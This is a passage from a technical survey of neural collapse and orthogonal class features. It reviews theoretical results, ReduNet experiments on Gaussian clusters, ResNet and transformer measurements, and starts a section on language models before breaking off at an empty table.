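| Min and colleagues | Orthogonally separable | At least $K$ units | None | Directional collapse, orthogonal class means |
| Hong and Ling, two layers | Each class meets a linear condition | At least $K$ units | Penalties on features and classifier weights | Point collapse, orthogonal frame |
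| Hong and Ling, three layers | Inputs of length one, no two parallel | First layer of order $N\ln N$, times a factor that depends on the data | The same penalties | Point collapse, orthogonal frame |
| Jacot and colleagues | Linearly independent after the first layer | First layer of at least $N$ units, later layers never wider than the one before | Weight decay | Near point collapse; orthogonal frame under further conditions |
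| Beaglehole and colleagues | Linearly independent inputs | Enough random units to approximate a kernel | None | Near point collapse, orthogonal frame |

### When a shallow network can reach point collapse

Hong and Ling start from the data-free model with non-negative features, whose optimum is an orthogonal frame, and ask whether a ReLU layer can produce that frame from given inputs. Each unit must be active for only one class and have the same output for all of that class's samples. A two-layer network without offsets can therefore reach the optimum exactly when every class $k$ has a vector $\beta_k$ with

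$$\beta_k^\top x = 1 \text{ for every } x \text{ in class } k, \qquad \beta_k^\top x \le 0 \text{ for every other } x.$$

If these vectors exist, one unit per class is enough; otherwise, adding units does not help. They do not exist for the six points on the circle. For class A, the input at 0 degrees requires the first coordinate of $\beta$ to be 1, but the inputs at 30 and −30 degrees then have inner products with $\beta$ that add up to 1.73 instead of the required 2. Similarly, four random points of one class on an ordinary sphere almost never satisfy the condition, because they impose four equations on three unknowns. Such a network can achieve at most directional collapse on these data.

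In higher dimensions, point collapse becomes easier. For Gaussian mixtures with $K$ classes of $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, Hong and Ling prove the following:

- If $d \ge Kn$, the vectors $\beta_k$ exist with probability one.
- If $d$ exceeds $(K+1)n/2$ by a margin that becomes small relative to $n$ for large classes, they exist with high probability however noisy the data are.
- If $d$ is smaller but sufficiently above $n$, they exist with high probability when the noise is low compared with the separation between the class means.

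They checked these results numerically for two classes of 300 samples. With strong noise, collapse became possible at about 450 dimensions, which is $(K+1)n/2$. Collapse became possible at about the same dimension when both classes had the same mean, which makes their distributions identical, so no classifier can beat chance on held-out samples.

Hong and Ling prove a more general result about two-unit classifiers for two clusters with opposite means. Some collapsed classifier has a test error of order $1/n^2$ when the noise is low, but every collapsed classifier has an error close to one half when the noise is strong and there are enough dimensions. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves approximate collapse together with small test error for well-separated data.

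These results describe the best solution, which training may not reach. Hong and Ling ran stochastic gradient descent for 100,000 passes on two classes of 300 samples with opposite means of length one. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.18 per coordinate, NC1 fell below 0.0001 except at 330 dimensions, the fewest they tried. When the standard deviation was 0.8 or more, adding dimensions no longer lowered NC1, although a collapsed solution certainly exists with 600 or more dimensions.

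Point collapse does not require orthogonal separability either. With noise of 0.18 in 600 dimensions, about 12% of same-class pairs are more than 90 degrees apart. This violates Min and colleagues' assumption, yet the vectors $\beta_k$ exist.

A third layer removes most of the restrictions on the data. If the first layer has random weights and is wide enough, its outputs are linearly independent, and the next layer can collapse any classes. Hong and Ling tested this on 5,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. Wider first layers brought the features closer to an orthogonal frame, but with 20,000 units the deviation was still about 0.001 after 100,000 passes.

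### Wide networks with weight decay

Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent itself leads to collapse in deep networks that end in at least two linear layers. They use squared error with weight decay and a smooth activation function whose slope is always positive, which excludes the ReLU. The proof follows training in two stages. The network first fits the labels while its weights stay fairly close to their initial values. Weight decay then slowly balances the linear layers, so that

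$$W_L^\top W_L \approx W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top,$$

where $W_L$ is the last weight matrix and $W_{L-1}$ the one before it.

This balance leads to point collapse. Once the network fits the labels, its outputs for a class are nearly identical, so the features within that class can differ only in directions that $W_L$ maps to zero. But the features are outputs of $W_{L-1}$, and balance means that $W_{L-1}$ produces almost nothing in those directions. The features of a class must therefore be nearly identical. Halving the weight decay roughly doubles the number of steps that the proof requires for this stage.

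Orthogonality needs a separate argument, based on condition numbers. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero singular value. If the $K$ class means are linearly independent, the matrix they form has condition number 1 exactly when they are mutually orthogonal and equal in length. If the product of all $m$ linear layers has condition number $c$, the matrix of class means has condition number at most about $c^{1/m}$.

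This bound approaches 1 slowly as linear layers are added. Suppose $c$ is 100 and there are two classes whose means have equal length. With ten linear layers, the bound is 1.58, so the angle between the means can be as small as 65 degrees. With a hundred layers, the angle must be at least 87 degrees.

The proof also needs a bound on $c$. Jacot and colleagues derive one bound for solutions with the lowest possible loss and another for solutions that remain stable under large learning rates. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches either kind of solution. Their proof of point collapse requires a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with depth, while the stability argument is useful only for much larger learning rates.

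Their experiments also show that the two properties depend on different factors. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with one to five linear layers at the end, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with one to six. Adding linear layers brought the class means in the last hidden layer much closer to an orthogonal frame but had little effect on NC1.

### Average gradient outer products

Beaglehole and colleagues explain collapse by how strongly a network's predictions depend on each direction of the input. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input, with one column per output, the average gradient outer product is

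$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i)J(x_i)^\top.$$

Multiplying the data by $M^{1/2}$ shrinks directions that have little effect on the predictions. The Deep RFM method uses this to build a network without training its weights by gradient descent. For each layer, it fits a kernel predictor (a flexible non-linear regression) to the current features, multiplies the features by $M^{1/2}$, and applies a layer of random units.

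With a linear predictor $B^\top x$ that fits the labels exactly, a single multiplication gives both properties at once. The derivative matrix is $B$ for every input, so $M = BB^\top$. The inner product of two transformed samples is then

$$x_i^\top M x_j = (B^\top x_i)^\top(B^\top x_j) = y_i^\top y_j.$$

Under full collapse, the inner product of two samples' features is 1 if they have the same label and 0 if they do not, so each class collapses to a point and the points are mutually orthogonal. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as samples, a linear model can fit any labels exactly. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that if the kernel is close enough to linear, each layer of Deep RFM brings the inner products closer to these values of 1 and 0 by a constant factor, up to a small error.

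In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the centred features were close to a simplex frame after 18 layers. This is consistent with the theorem, but it cannot confirm that the features were orthogonal before centring.

For ordinary networks, the evidence is mostly about collapse within classes. Beaglehole and colleagues split each fully connected layer into a linear part related to $M$ and a remainder that contains the ReLU, and found that the linear part caused most of the fall in NC1. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the layer's average gradient outer product had a mean of 0.74, both for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on MNIST. The class means moved strongly towards a regular frame only in the last layer. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute this to the small initial weights in these experiments, which favour low-dimensional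 features.

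## Experiments with Gaussian clusters on a circle and a sphere

ReduNet can compute the feature of a new input, whereas the proofs about coding rate reduction only describe the best positions for the training features. Chan and colleagues derived its layers from the steps of gradient ascent on coding rate reduction, and tested the network on small Gaussian clusters in two and three dimensions, where a plot can show every feature.

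### How one layer works

Suppose $m$ features of length one enter a layer, and $m_j$ of them belong to class $j$. The columns of $Z$ are all the features, and the columns of $Z_j$ are those of class $j$. With $n$ dimensions and precision $\varepsilon$, let $\alpha = n/(m\varepsilon^2)$ and $\alpha_j = n/(m_j\varepsilon^2)$. The layer then consists of five steps:

1. Compute the expansion matrix $E = \alpha(I+\alpha ZZ^\top)^{-1}$ from all features.
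2. Compute one compression matrix per class, $C_j = \alpha_j(I+\alpha_j Z_jZ_j^\top)^{-1}$, from the features of that class.
3. Estimate how likely each feature $z$ is to belong to class $j$:
$$\hat\pi_j(z) = \frac{\exp(-\lambda\lVert C_jz\rVert)}{\sum_i \exp(-\lambda\lVert C_iz\rVert)}.$$
4. Move the feature by a step of size $\eta$, from $z$ to $z+\eta\big(Ez-\sum_j \tfrac{m_j}{m}\,\hat\pi_j(z)\,C_jz\big)$.
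5. Divide the result by its length, so that the feature returns to the circle or sphere.

The first layer uses the input points as its features, and each later layer uses the output of the layer before it. Building the network therefore takes one forward pass through the training data, with no back-propagation (the usual method of computing how each parameter affects the loss).

Chan and colleagues show that $Ez$ is $\alpha$ times the part of a feature $z$ that a ridge regression on all the features fails to reproduce. A ridge regression is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Similarly, $C_jz$ is the part that the features of class $j$ fail to reproduce. It is short if $z$ fits the class and long otherwise, so step 3 can use its length to estimate membership.

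The exact gradient of the coding rate reduction requires each point's class, which is unknown for a new point. The estimate lets a new point pass through the network using only the stored matrices and steps 3 to 5. In the algorithm that Chan and colleagues published in 2021, the training points also move according to the estimate, although their labels are known. The labels therefore affect the result only through the compression matrices.

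A simpler formula shows which way a layer moves a class. Consider a direction along which all features together have mean squared extent $s$ and those of class $j$ have $s_j$. If it is a principal direction of both sets and the membership estimate is correct, step 4 changes a feature's component along it in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+ns/\varepsilon^2}-\frac{1}{1+ns_j/\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is negative when $s_j$ is smaller than $s$ and positive when it is larger. So a layer shrinks a class along directions where the data as a whole extend further than the class does, and stretches it along directions where the class extends further. The textbook chapter *Deep Representations as Unrolled Optimization* describes the baseline for the underlying comparison as a "lazy" representation that models all the data as one big Gaussian.

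### A layer applied to two clusters

Take two clusters of 500 points on a circle, centred at 0 and 60 degrees, each with an angular standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. Let the step size be 0.5 and the precision 0.1. For a point of class A at 6 degrees, the first layer works as follows:

- All points together have mean squared extent 0.745 along 30 degrees, halfway between the clusters, and 0.255 along 120 degrees. The matrix $E$ multiplies components along these directions by 0.0013 and 0.0038, so it pushes harder where the data extend less.
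- Class A has extent 0.990 along its own direction and 0.0099 across it. Its compression matrix multiplies the two components by 0.0020 and 0.134.
- The length of $C_Az$ is 0.014 and that of $C_Bz$ is 0.109, so the estimate favours class A.
- After the step and the rescaling, the point lies at 5.78 degrees. A point at the centre of the class moves from 0 to −0.03 degrees, away from class B.

The membership estimate depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 500, which Chan and colleagues used when they built a ReduNet for photographs, the estimated probability that the point belongs to class A is close to 100%. With $\lambda = 1$, it would be only 52%. They list no value of $\lambda$ with the settings of their Gaussian experiments.

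In this example, one layer reduces a point's distance from the class centre by about 3%, and the rate rises towards 10% as the class tightens. The spread falls from 5.7 degrees to less than 0.1 degrees in about 60 layers. The classes turn away from each other much more slowly. The following values come from the same formulas, treating the layers as small continuous steps and the membership estimates as correct:

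| Layers | Angle between the classes | Coding rate reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 1.29 |
| 200 | 70° | 1.90 |
| 500 | 79° | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 86° | 1.96 |
| 2,000 | 89.4° | 1.96 |

Near a right angle, each layer removes only about 0.2% of the remaining deviation, so 200 layers reduce a small deviation by a third and 2,000 layers reduce it by a factor of 50. The same rate applies to three clusters of 500 points in three dimensions.

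In a ReduNet with these settings, each class collapses early, and the classes become orthogonal last. Min and colleagues proved the reverse order for shallow ReLU networks, where classes become orthogonal early and collapse to single rays later.

### Two clusters on a circle and three on a sphere

In the 2020 paper, Chan and colleagues drew 500 points from each of two Gaussians in the plane, with means on the unit circle, and divided each point by its length. They did the same with three Gaussians in three-dimensional space. The spread was 0.1 in both experiments. Both runs used 2,000 layers, a step size of 0.5 and a precision of 0.1, as confirmed by the code that Chan, Yu and colleagues released.

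On the circle, the points of each class converged to a single cluster, and the two clusters were about 90 degrees apart. On the sphere, each class also converged to one cluster, and the three clusters were orthogonal to one another. Chan and colleagues also report that the coding rate reduction rose through the layers and converged stably. The 2021 paper presents the three-cluster experiment in its main text, with the same settings and outcome. An appendix shows similar results from further runs with two clusters on the circle and three on the sphere.

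Almost all of this evidence consists of plots:

- Scatter plots show the points before and after the network.
- Heat maps in the 2020 paper show the absolute cosine between every pair of points.
- Curves show the coding rates at each layer.

For the final features, the papers report only the approximate angle, not the largest angle within a class, the largest cosine between classes or the coding rate reduction. The calculated maximum of the coding rate reduction would be 1.96 for two clusters on the circle and 4.07 for three on the sphere. The heat maps use absolute cosines, so they can't show whether all features of a class point the same way along their line, but the scatter plots can.

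The text does not give the cluster means either. For the sphere, the 2020 paper says only that they lie "uniformly" on it, which could mean random or evenly spaced. The starting angles matter because clusters that started at right angles to each other would only have to become tighter. The experiment would then show that the network can collapse each class to a single direction, but not that it can make classes orthogonal.

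The rate curves are weak evidence of the angle between classes. In the example with clusters 60 degrees apart, the coding rate reduction reaches 97% of its maximum after 200 layers, when the classes are still 20 degrees short of orthogonal. Chan and colleagues (2021) write that a couple of hundred layers would be enough for the sphere, and suggest stopping when new layers bring diminishing returns. That criterion works for maximizing the rate reduction, but someone who needs orthogonal classes should check the angle directly.

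The missing measurements would be easy to make, because Chan, Yu and colleagues also released a PyTorch version of ReduNet with demonstration notebooks for the two- and three-dimensional clusters.

### Is the spread a variance or a standard deviation?

Both papers set $\sigma = 0.1$ but define $\sigma$ differently. The 2020 paper writes the Gaussians as $\mathcal N(\mu, \sigma I)$ and calls 0.1 a variance when it describes the sphere. The 2021 paper writes $\mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$, which makes 0.1 the standard deviation. A variance of 0.1 would give a standard deviation of 0.316 and make the clusters more than three times as wide.

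The commands in the released code set a parameter named "noise" to 0.1, and that name fits either reading. The geometry gives a better clue. The membership estimate assigns a point to the class whose line is closer, so wide clusters would send some points to the wrong class. For two clusters on the circle, the share of points closer to the wrong line would be:

| Angle between the means | If 0.1 is the standard deviation | If 0.1 is the variance |
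|---|---|---|
| 60° | Less than one in a million | 6% |
| 90° | Less than one in a million | 2.5% |

Even the 2.5% would mean about a dozen stray points from each class of 500. Chan and colleagues report that samples of the same class converged to a single cluster, and they mention no strays. Both this result and the corrected formula in the later paper fit a standard deviation of 0.1. The 2020 description therefore most likely contains a notation error, and the clusters started with an angular spread of about 6 degrees rather than nearly 20.

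### Are the clusters 45 or 90 degrees apart?

The 2021 paper gives the angle between clusters on the sphere as approximately $\pi/4$, or 45 degrees, and states that this agrees with the optimal solution. Two sentences later it describes the clusters as orthogonal, which contradicts the first figure because orthogonal clusters are 90 degrees apart.

The correct angle is $\pi/2$. Three single directions that are all $\pi/4$ apart have a coding rate reduction of 3.30, well below the maximum of 4.07 at right angles. They would also be unstable under the algorithm, because further layers would keep pushing them apart.

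The wrong angle probably came from adapting the 2020 description of two clusters on the circle, which has $\pi/2$ in the same place. The passage follows that description closely, still refers to "these two distributions" after introducing three, and gives one of the three classes two-dimensional points.

### New points from the same clusters

In both papers, Chan and colleagues also drew new points from the same Gaussians and passed them through the finished network. They found that new points of each class consistently converged to the same cluster as the training points, or, more specifically in the 2021 paper, to the same cluster centre.

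This is direct evidence that held-out samples can reach the directions of the training samples, but the papers describe it in a single sentence. They do not state how many new points there were, how far these landed from the cluster centres, or whether any went to the wrong centre. The test is also easy, because with a standard deviation of 0.1 and means at least 60 degrees apart, practically every new point starts closer to its own class's line than to any other.

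### More clusters than dimensions

Chan and colleagues also tried more than two clusters on the circle, where their theorem does not apply because the plane has too few dimensions. They show two runs, one with 2,500 layers and one with 4,000, both with a step size of 0.5 and a precision of 0.1. They again present the results as plots and report no measured angles.

Chan and colleagues conclude that ReduNet still promotes separation between classes. In the 2,500-layer run, however, the network "merged" two "linearly correlated" clusters into one on the same line. They consider this consistent with an objective that groups data into linear subspaces.

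The phrase "linearly correlated" suggests that the two clusters began on opposite sides of the origin. If they did, the algorithm explains why they stayed on one line. Replacing a point $z$ by $-z$ changes the sign of $Ez$ and $C_jz$ but not the length of $C_jz$. The membership estimates for $z$ and $-z$ are therefore identical, and every layer moves the two points by equal and opposite amounts. The network cannot distinguish opposite clusters or bring them to the same point, so they end up at opposite ends of a shared line.

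The objective itself does little to prevent such merging. In a plane with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit of 1.96 for two classes applies to any number of classes. The table gives the values for equally large classes that each lie on a single line:

| Classes | Arrangement | Coding rate reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two lines at right angles | 1.96 |
| 3 | Three lines 60° apart | 1.96 |
| 3 | Two classes on one line, the third at right angles | 1.91 |
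| 4 | Four lines 45° apart | 1.96 |
| 4 | Two classes on each of two perpendicular lines | 1.96 |

Merging two of three classes lowers the coding rate reduction by only 3%, and merging four classes in pairs does not lower it. The coding rate reduction can therefore be high even when the lines of different classes overlap completely.

For three classes, the merged arrangement is not a local maximum, because moving the two lines slightly apart raises the score. But the layers would separate the lines extremely slowly. With 500 points per class and correct membership estimates, each layer widens a small angle between them by about 0.05%, so 2,500 layers would widen it by a factor of only 3.4. Lines that start half a degree apart would end less than two degrees apart. Errors in the membership estimate make separation even harder, because they pull both classes towards the line between them.

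These runs also limit a more general statement in a footnote to the 2021 paper, which says that when there are too few dimensions, the subspaces may not be orthogonal but tend to be "maximally incoherent", with directions that overlap as little as possible. Two classes on the same line overlap completely. The nearest-subspace classifier that Chan and colleagues propose, which picks the class whose subspace is closest to the feature, could not distinguish them, although a linear classifier could separate clusters at opposite ends of the line.

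### Why these runs cannot show a preference for single directions

All the Gaussian runs that Chan and colleagues report have at least as many clusters as dimensions, which leaves orthogonal classes only one dimension each. Their success therefore shows that ReduNet can find single orthogonal directions when each class is limited to one dimension, but not what it would do if more were available.

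The formula for a layer's movement explains why the lack of room causes collapse. A layer shrinks a class along a direction only if the data as a whole extend further in that direction than the class does. In the plane, class B extends along the direction perpendicular to class A's line, at least once the classes are nearly orthogonal. The extent of all the data in that direction is then about one half, while class A's is close to zero, so every layer compresses class A strongly.

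Suppose two clusters in four dimensions have means at right angles and a spread of 0.1 in every direction. Along the two directions perpendicular to both means, each class has about the same spread as the whole dataset. Expansion and compression cancel there, so only the rescaling to length one shrinks the features, by about 0.05% per layer instead of 3% or more.

Chance differences between the classes then become important. If class A extends slightly further than class B along one of the unused directions, the layer stretches class A and shrinks class B there, which increases the difference. With 500 points per class, random variation is typically large enough for this effect to outweigh the rescaling. The formula thus predicts that the classes will eventually spread into the extra dimensions, which agrees with the higher score of two dimensions per class in four-dimensional space.

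An experiment with artificial waves gives some idea of what happens in a space with more dimensions. Chan and colleagues sampled 400 training signals of 150 points each, with noisy sine waves as one class and noisy square waves as the other. They passed each signal through seven filters, which gave 1,050 numbers for each signal, and built a version of ReduNet that treats all shifted copies of a signal as members of the same class. The network had 2,000 layers, with a step size and precision of 0.1.

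The heat maps for this experiment show that the network mapped the two classes to orthogonal subspaces, for both the training signals and 400 new ones. But in this version of ReduNet, a class generally cannot collapse to a single direction. Shifting the input shifts the feature by the same amount, so a signal and its shifted copy have the same feature only if shifting leaves that feature unchanged. Each class needs several dimensions for the features of its shifted signals, but the two classes can still be orthogonal.

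## Measurements on images and other real data

In the Gaussian experiments, there was room for only one feature dimension per class. Networks for real images usually have many more feature dimensions than classes, so their classes can be orthogonal without each collapsing to a single direction.

### A ResNet trained for coding rate reduction

Chan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to maximise coding rate reduction (MCR²) with ordinary gradient steps instead of ReduNet's layer-by-layer construction. They replaced the last linear layer with a two-layer network that outputs 128-dimensional features. Each training step used a batch of 1,000 images, and the squared precision $\varepsilon^2$ was 0.5.

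The features of different classes became almost orthogonal, but the classes did not collapse to single directions. Each class filled about a dozen dimensions, and the ten classes together filled nearly 120 of the 128. This agrees with the ReduNet theorem, which predicts orthogonal classes that together use all the available dimensions.

The trained network's final coding rate reduction of 48.6 also rules out a single direction per class. With these settings and features of length one, ten orthogonal classes have a coding rate reduction of 13.6 if each has one direction, and 50.8 if each evenly fills 12 or 13 dimensions.

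The direct evidence for orthogonality is a heat map of cosines, for which Chan and colleagues give no mean or largest value. The coding rate of all the features together provides some support. It was 69.3, close to the maximum of 70.3, which is reached only when features extend equally in all 128 directions. Classes that evenly fill 12 or 13 dimensions each can reach that maximum only if their subspaces are orthogonal. The coding rate is calculated without subtracting a mean, and the paper mentions no centring for the heat map, so both results concern the angles between the features themselves.

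The extra dimensions seem to represent visible differences within a class. For the bird and ship classes, Chan and colleagues selected the images whose features aligned best with each of the class's ten main directions. Images aligned with the same direction shared shapes, textures or styles, and looked clearly different from images aligned with other directions.

A classifier assigned each test image to the class whose subspace was nearest to the image's feature, using 30 dimensions per class. Its accuracy was 92.2%, and it stayed between 92.1% and 92.6% with 10 to 50 dimensions per class. Ten 30-dimensional subspaces cannot all be mutually orthogonal in a 128-dimensional space, so this classifier does not need orthogonal subspaces to achieve good accuracy.

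The method needs large batches. Halving the batch to 500 images, or about 50 per class, reduced accuracy to 82.3%. With 512 feature dimensions, accuracy was 88.6% for batches of 1,000 and 92.4% for batches of 2,000.

### The same comparison with cross-entropy

Chan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy and examined the output of its second-to-last layer. Judging by their singular values, all the features together filled slightly more than ten dimensions, compared with nearly 120 when trained with coding rate reduction.

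A total of ten dimensions is consistent with each of the ten classes having its own direction, but also with every class spreading through the same ten dimensions. Even if each class has its own direction, the directions need not be orthogonal, since ten directions only 60 degrees apart can also span ten dimensions. The paper includes a cosine heat map for this network but does not describe the angles.

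### What the label-noise results show

In another experiment, Chan and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones. The table also includes their results for OLÉ, the loss by Lezama and colleagues that rewards orthogonality but not extra dimensions.

| Share of labels corrupted | Cross-entropy | OLÉ | Coding rate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9% | not given | 94.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
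| 20% | 86.1% | 86.0% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 40% | 72.4% | 71.7% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 60.3% | 61.0% | 84.3% |

With half the labels corrupted, the network trained for coding rate reduction was 24 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with cross-entropy. The 94.0% figure for clean labels is less certain, because the same paper elsewhere gives 92.2% for its standard settings.

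Orthogonality alone probably does not explain this robustness. OLÉ produced nearly orthogonal classes in the experiments by Lezama and colleagues, yet here it did about as well as cross-entropy. The extra dimensions within each class may explain the robustness, and Chan and colleagues favour this explanation. But the methods also differ in other ways, and the paper reports no angles or class dimensions for networks trained on corrupted labels.

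The coding rate of all features together converged to the same value at every level of label corruption, while the rates of the individual classes depended on the level. Chan and colleagues conclude that training compresses only the samples with valid labels. If so, a class would collapse less when more of its labels are wrong, but the rates cannot show where the mislabelled samples end up.

Coding rate reduction did not keep this advantage when the noise was in the images. With added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.06, its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 89.7% for cross-entropy.

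### ReduNet on handwritten digits

Chan and colleagues tested two ReduNet designs on all ten MNIST digits, each trained on only ten images per digit. One design treated all rotated copies of an image as the same class, and the other did the same for shifted copies. For rotation, they sampled each image at 200 angles and 15 distances from its centre, so that rotating the image only shifts the samples. Both designs passed the images through random filters before the first layer.

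| | Rotation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 100 | 100 |
| Random filters | 20 | 75 |
| Layers | 40 | 25 |
| Copies of each image in the tests | 20 | 16 |
| Accuracy on training images | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on copies of training images | 100% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy on new images | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy on copies of new images | 61.0% | 83.8% |

Heat maps show that the network mapped the training images and their copies to ten nearly orthogonal subspaces. These results support orthogonality but not collapse to single directions. This version of ReduNet generally prevents that collapse, as in the experiment with artificial waves.

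For new images, Chan and colleagues report a histogram of absolute cosines for each design. Each pair is a training image and a test image from a different class, with copies of both included. They conclude from the rotation histogram and the coding rates that the network generalises to the test data. They mention no centring here either, so the cosines directly measure how close the features are to orthogonal.

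But such a histogram can show mostly near-zero cosines even if many test images land in the wrong subspace. A misplaced test image is close to only one of the nine other classes. At 61% accuracy, 39% of test images are misclassified, so only 0.39/9, or about 4%, of the different-class pairs match a test image with the class the network wrongly chose. The other 96% could all have cosines near zero. A histogram of same-class pairs would show whether test images land near the training images of their own class, but the paper does not include one.

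The paper gives 4 million pairs for rotation and 2.56 million for translation, counting every possible pair. With ten test images per class, a tenth of these pairs would come from the same class, so either the histograms include same-class pairs or the stated numbers are slightly too high.

Adding filters made the training classes more orthogonal in both designs, but accuracy on new images rose by different amounts. For rotation, going from 5 to 20 filters raised accuracy on copies of training images from 83.8% to 100%, but raised accuracy on new images only from 56% to 61%. For translation, going from 5 to 75 filters raised accuracy on new images from 68% to 84%.

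The best-known accuracies come from a separate translation experiment with 500 training images, 16 filters and 30 layers. The network as constructed was 89.8% accurate on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Chan and colleagues then added a linear layer and trained the whole network with cross-entropy on the full MNIST training set, which raised accuracy to 97.8%. The same architecture reached 93.2% when they started this training from random parameters.

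The 97.8% shows that the construction is a useful starting point for training, but not that the final features are orthogonal. The additional training used far more images and a loss that does not specifically reward orthogonality, and the paper reports no cosines from after that training.

Earlier ReduNet experiments used only two digit classes. They are a much weaker test of orthogonality because they have only one pair of classes to compare, instead of the 45 pairs among ten classes.

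### The 2020 baseline for neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers have been studied much more widely. Papyan and colleagues trained three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They trained with cross-entropy and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), for 300 or 350 passes through the data. They trained 480 networks and analysed the one with the lowest test error for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and network family.

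Within-class scatter, measured by the original NC1, fell during training and kept falling well after the training error was close to zero. It fell much further on some datasets than on others. In *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read the final values off the 2020 plots as about 0.0001 for MNIST and more than 1 for ImageNet.

A value of 1 means that, averaged over the directions in which class means differ, the scatter within classes is about as large as the scatter between them. The ImageNet features had therefore not collapsed to points, even though this training set had only 600 images per class and the networks had fitted almost all of them. The exact value may be unreliable, because Xu and Liu found that the formula divides by very small numbers when there are a thousand classes.

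The class means also moved towards a simplex frame. Their lengths became more equal, and the cosines between them approached $-1/(K-1)$. Papyan and colleagues subtracted the overall mean before measuring the lengths and cosines, so these results do not establish an orthogonal frame.

In a standard ResNet or DenseNet, the last hidden features are averages of ReLU outputs, so the uncentred class means cannot form a simplex frame. They could be orthogonal or separated by smaller angles. The overall mean would distinguish these cases, but the 2020 paper does not report it. The clearest evidence of orthogonal uncentred means on real images comes from networks trained in other ways, such as those Kini and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss and a ReLU, or the small network Min and colleagues trained on three digits.

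An average pairwise cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between $K$ centred class means is weaker evidence for a simplex frame than it looks. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that centred class means of equal length always have this average, even if the individual angles are very unequal, because centred means sum to zero.

For example, four class means at the corners of a square centered at the origin have two pairs with cosine −1 and four pairs with cosine 0. The average cosine is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron.

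The 2020 results do not have this problem, because Papyan and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the cosines and their average absolute deviation from $-1/(K-1)$. For the square, these are 0.47 and 0.44, while for a tetrahedron both are zero.

### The scatter that remains on hard data

Zhu and colleagues divide the spread of each class by the length of its uncentred mean. The spread is the root mean square distance of the features from the class mean. The average ratio was 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST and about 0.33 on ImageNet, a value they attribute to 2024 measurements by Cui and colleagues.

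If the features of a class are equally long, a ratio of $r$ means that the average cosine between two of them is about $1/(1+r^2)$. This cosine is above 0.999999 for MNIST and about 0.90 for ImageNet, where it corresponds to an angle of roughly 25 degrees. The MNIST classes have almost perfectly collapsed, while typical ImageNet features of the same class still differ clearly in direction.

An uncentred class mean includes any component that all classes share, and a large shared component makes the angles between features small whether or not they belong to the same class. Even a cosine of 0.90 therefore does not show that each ImageNet class has its own direction. The shared component also explains how the ratio can be well below 1 on a dataset where NC1, which removes that component, is above 1. The ratio does not compare classes, so it is not evidence for or against an orthogonal frame.

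The remaining scatter is larger in classes that are harder for the network to classify. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified some classes with 100% accuracy and others with as little as 16%. According to Zhu and colleagues, the classifier's weight vectors had similar lengths but unequal angles, with larger angles for the easy classes. This departs from both a simplex frame and collapse. Zhu and colleagues also number the properties differently from other papers, using "NC2" for the collapse of scatter within classes.

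They attribute the remaining scatter to the difficulty of the task and to modern training methods such as early stopping and data augmentation. Training methods cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2020 networks trained for hundreds of passes without augmentation and still had an NC1 above 1 on ImageNet.

### Intermediate layers and vision transformers

Most measurements concern only the last hidden layer. Liu (2024), in *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, looked at earlier layers of a five-layer fully connected network and a vision transformer, both trained on FashionMNIST. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them in a series of blocks that exchange information between patches.

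For each layer, Liu measured how often the nearest class mean gave the correct label. In the fully connected network, this accuracy was already high at the fourth layer. In transformers with one to four blocks, it did not become high until one layer after the last block. Liu also reports that the fully connected layers inside the blocks did not directly show neural collapse.

Nearest-mean accuracy is a weak test of both properties. In the earlier example, all six points on the circle lie nearest to their own class mean before the map is applied, even though the classes are 60 degrees apart and each spans 12 degrees. Centring does not affect this measure, because subtracting the same vector from all features and means leaves the distances between them unchanged. The results therefore support neither an orthogonal frame nor a simplex frame.

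The lack of collapse in the transformer may also reflect incomplete training. Its best training accuracy was 93.9%, well short of zero error.

Liu then fixed the weights of these layers to simplex frames. This reduced the trainable parameters in a three-block transformer from 9.5 million to 3.2 million, and test accuracy barely changed (89.80% to 89.78%). The network can therefore work with such weights, but the result does not show that the features form a simplex frame.

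Pan measured intermediate layers more directly, using the smallest cosine within a class and the largest cosine between classes. Neural collapse was sharper in deeper networks, and stronger weight decay enhanced it across layers. The accompanying theory covers batch-normalised features, for which the expected cosine between classes is $-1/(K-1)$, which suggests a simplex frame. The strongly regularised networks of Súkeník and colleagues also showed collapse in every layer.

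### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. One can treat each possible next token as a class, so that all the contexts followed by "house" in a text belong to one class. There are then tens of thousands of classes, and their sizes vary enormously.

Abrahao measured 14 language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. Abrahao grouped the tokens into ten categories and divided the variance of the features near the end of each model into three parts. The table shows three of the models.

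| Source of variance | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
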